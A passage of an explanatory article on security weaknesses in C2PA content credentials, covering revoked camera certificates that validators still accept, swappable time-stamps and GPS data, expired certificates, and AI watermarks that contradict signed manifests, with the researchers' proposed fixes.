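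Phones have a related weakness, since an August 2026 report described how signing by apps fails on Android devices that an attacker has compromised.

### Revoked certificates that still pass

Revoking a certificate protects readers only if their software checks for revocation, a check that C2PA leaves optional. In September 2025 the available tools skipped it by default, according to PetaPixel. When Horshack forced the check, the false pictures failed. Horshack then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading manifests, to make the check the default, a change that Nikon could not make itself.

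Some validators were still accepting the pug in 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the white paper discussed earlier, is by Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and ten colleagues. They include Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, who had already criticized C2PA publicly, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. Golaszewski and Krawetz presented the analysis online in February 2026, as UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026) announced, and the white paper and full technical study followed on April 23.

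The team checked one of Horshack's signed AI images with two validators that conform to C2PA's rules. Adobe's Inspect website reported the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit's result may have been correct for an unrelated reason.

The white paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and Adobe's result to "over six months later". These dates cannot both be right, because the paper was published on April 23, less than six months after the start of November. PetaPixel reported on September 22 that Horshack's pictures failed a forced revocation check, so the certificate was no longer valid by then. September to April is about seven months, which suggests that the interval is right and the month is wrong.

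C2PA made the revocation check optional out of concern for privacy. The only method it permits is for the validator to ask the certificate's issuer about that particular certificate, which tells the issuer that somebody is looking at a picture signed with it. The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photo, so the request would identify the exact picture. C2PA forbids the older method, in which a validator downloads a full list of revoked certificates and searches it without telling anyone what it is looking for. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA should do the reverse, since a list reveals less about the reader. They are right about privacy, although a list could become very long if a phone maker had to revoke a separate certificate for each photo from a faulty model.

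Editing can hide a revoked certificate even from a validator that checks for revocation. If a newspaper had cropped and signed the pug image in early September 2025, a reader's validator could accept the camera's manifest because its hash matched, without checking the camera's certificate again. It would find nothing wrong with the chain, because the newspaper's own certificate would be valid.

### Changing the date or the place

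The full version of *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* tests version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the Conformance Program against five goals. C2PA claims two of these goals, that validators can detect tampering with a manifest and with the parts of the file that the hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues add three they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, validators with the same rules and trust lists should agree with each other, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

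Time-stamps failed because the time-stamping authority signs only after the camera has signed. Nothing the camera signed refers to the time-stamp, so a validator can't tell whether the one in the file is the original. The team found this weakness with formal analysis, which represents the exchange of messages mathematically and searches for outcomes that the rules allow but that defeat their purpose. They then changed the time-stamp on a real file, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

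An honest time-stamp authority certifies only the present moment, so replacing a time-stamp should only make a photo look newer. That still helps a deceiver, because presenting an old photo as recent is a familiar way to mislead people about a flood or a war. A late time-stamp isn't suspicious in itself, since C2PA lets a newsroom add one to a photo that the camera signed offline. If the camera also recorded the time from its own clock in a created assertion, a careful picture editor could notice that the dates conflict. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting time-stamped evidence inside signed assertions, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

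Locations were easier to change. The Pixel 10 Pro that the team tested stored a photo's GPS position in a part of the file that the hash skips. When the team altered the position in a genuine photo, ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. The cryptography did not fail, because the signature had never covered the location, but the display was misleading because it showed unprotected information next to protected information.

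The white paper recommends protecting the entire file, including ordinary metadata. With that change alone, more honest photos would fail validation, such as one from which the photographer had deleted a home address. It therefore suggests additional signatures that would let people remove private details without invalidating the rest. Until the standard offers something similar, a validator could at least label the location as unsigned.

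Conforming validators also gave contradictory results when checking whether AI had made a particular picture. The white paper attributes the contradictions to loose policies, missing information such as which version of the rules a manifest follows, and a certification process that does not examine source code. One newsroom may therefore clear a photo that another rejects, even though both use approved validators.

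### A genuine file that expired

The team's last example is a genuine image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later on both the Verify site and Adobe's Inspect, although the file had not changed. The white paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

C2PA designed time-stamps to prevent this. Quinn promised in slides for IPTC that content signed with an unexpired certificate on the interim trust list would always count as valid under the old trust model. Whatever the exact cause in Arizona, the result is hard to reconcile with that promise. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and this file lasted little more than half that long.

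Adobe's Inspect thus accepted the AI-made pug image, whose certificate had been revoked, and rejected a real picture from a state government. The two results have different causes, but both depend on how a validator treats a certificate after signing. Strictly rejecting expired certificates does little to catch fakes if the same software doesn't check for revoked ones, and it makes old, real photos appear to fail validation.

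### What C2PA has changed

C2PA does not appear to have answered the study point by point in public. Its *Security Considerations* describes more modest aims than its critics do. C2PA aims to prevent unauthorised tampering with the content or the manifests, but offers no protection against the complete removal of manifests. It could therefore fairly object to part of the study, since it never promised to protect every byte.

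That defence doesn't work for revocation. A person with a compromised certificate can sign a new, entirely consistent manifest for any picture. A validator that ignores revocation will accept it, which defeats both of the goals that C2PA does claim.

Google and C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions before the study came out. Changes appeared in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification, which is dated three months before the study. The white paper does not list those changes. It reports that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns, and it describes optional revocation checks as an open problem in versions 2.2 to 2.4.

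The US National Security Agency views Content Credentials more favourably than Zieglar and colleagues do. In 2025 guidance written with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, it accepts that the credentials strengthen attribution but warns that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements, according to a summary in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tests this problem experimentally.

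### When the watermark contradicts the manifest

Validators do not check for the invisible watermarks that some AI generators add to their pictures. Nemecek and colleagues therefore asked whether a picture could have both a watermark identifying it as AI-made and a correctly signed manifest describing only an edit by a person.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, which hides 256 bits of data in each image. An unmarked image should match about half of those bits by chance, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if at least 192, or three-quarters, were correct. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average for random bits, so a false alarm would be very unlikely. They made seven versions of the set, for a total of 3,500 test images.

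| Version of the 500 images | Manifest | Fewest watermark bits read correctly, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | None | 105 (average 129) |
| Watermarked | None | 249 |
| Watermarked | States that AI made the image | 249 |
| Watermarked | Lists an edit, with no mention of AI | 249 |
| Recompressed as a JPEG | Lists an edit, with no mention of AI | 249 |
| Cropped by 10 per cent and enlarged again | Lists an edit, with no mention of AI | 231 |
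| Put through a simulated screenshot | Lists an edit, with no mention of AI | 232 |

All 2,000 images in the last four rows had an intact signature and a readable AI watermark. The Verify site identified one image as AI-generated when the researchers submitted it with the honest manifest, but presented the same pixels as edited by a person when they used the other manifest. Its only warning both times was that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own test certificate. The experiment shows that a validator doesn't compare the manifest with the pixels, but not that a C2PA-approved product would have signed these images.

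Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the specification permits the omission, but this is only partly right. The misleading manifest they print begins with c2pa.edited, and the specification requires the first action to be c2pa.created or c2pa.opened.

The weakness remains even when everyone follows the rules and acts honestly. Suppose a website strips the manifest from an AI-generated picture of a flood, and a blogger downloads the picture and crops it in C2PA software. The program accurately records that it opened and cropped a file. It doesn't record that the picture was made with AI, because nothing in the file's metadata indicates this. If a genuine photo of a flood loses its manifest on the same website and the blogger crops it too, its new manifest will list the same actions. A validator should report the earlier file's provenance as unknown in both cases. A reader can't tell the real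 photo from the generated picture by the edit history, but a watermark detector might be able to.

### Checking both signals

Nemecek and colleagues propose that validators read both the watermark and the manifest and flag any contradiction between them. In their test, this check caught all 2,000 contradictions and raised no false alarms on the other 1,500 images.

That perfect score covers a narrow set of conditions. The researchers used one strong watermark, knew in advance which one to look for, and did not test social media platforms. Many pictures would have no watermark to detect. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Attackers can also remove some watermarks or transplant them onto other pictures. If someone transplanted an AI watermark onto a genuine press photo, the joint check would flag the photo. A newsroom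 should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to ask for the original, not as proof of forgery.

The check could also label honest photographers' work as fake when no attacker is involved. All 500 test images were AI-made, so the test could not measure how the method treats real photographs. The published rule accepts only the code trainedAlgorithmicMedia as disclosure of AI use. If an editor removes a speck of dust from a real photo with a generative tool that watermarks its output, an accurate manifest will instead contain compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, the code for generative editing. The check would then find a watermark without the expected code and classify the photo as an "authenticated fake". Accepting the second code would be an easy correction, but a platform would need to make it before using the method on edited photographs.

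The researchers also suggest that C2PA require programs to look for an existing watermark before they sign. This would give editing software the kind of input check that the Z6III lacked. In the blogger's case, the program could warn that the picture appeared to be AI-made and record this in the new manifest, so that readers' software would not have to detect it later. But companies such as OpenAI have kept their watermark detectors private, which stands in the way of such a requirement.

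### Has anyone been deceived?

There appears to be no confirmed case on public record of someone using a valid camera credential to pass off a false photograph as real. Horshack put a name on the first forged picture and chose an obviously absurd image for the second. The UMBC team and Nemecek and colleagues altered or generated their own test files and published the results.

heise judged that the Nikon flaw had probably done little damage because so few people used the system, although the full extent of the problem took weeks to become known. The same low use gives forgers little incentive. A false photo can already spread without credentials, and few people who see it will check.

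The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A laundered photo would look like any other signed photo, and in the Nikon case the most widely available tools did not check for the one sign that something was wrong. The incentive to launder photos will increase as more viewers see labels such as "Captured with a camera" on YouTube and Instagram, which turn a camera's signature into a public endorsement. heise proposed that companies in the Content Authenticity Initiative test one another's new firmware for gaps like Nikon's, even if that delays a product. Horshack found the flaw about a week after the firmware came out, so such a test might well have caught it before any customer had a certificate.
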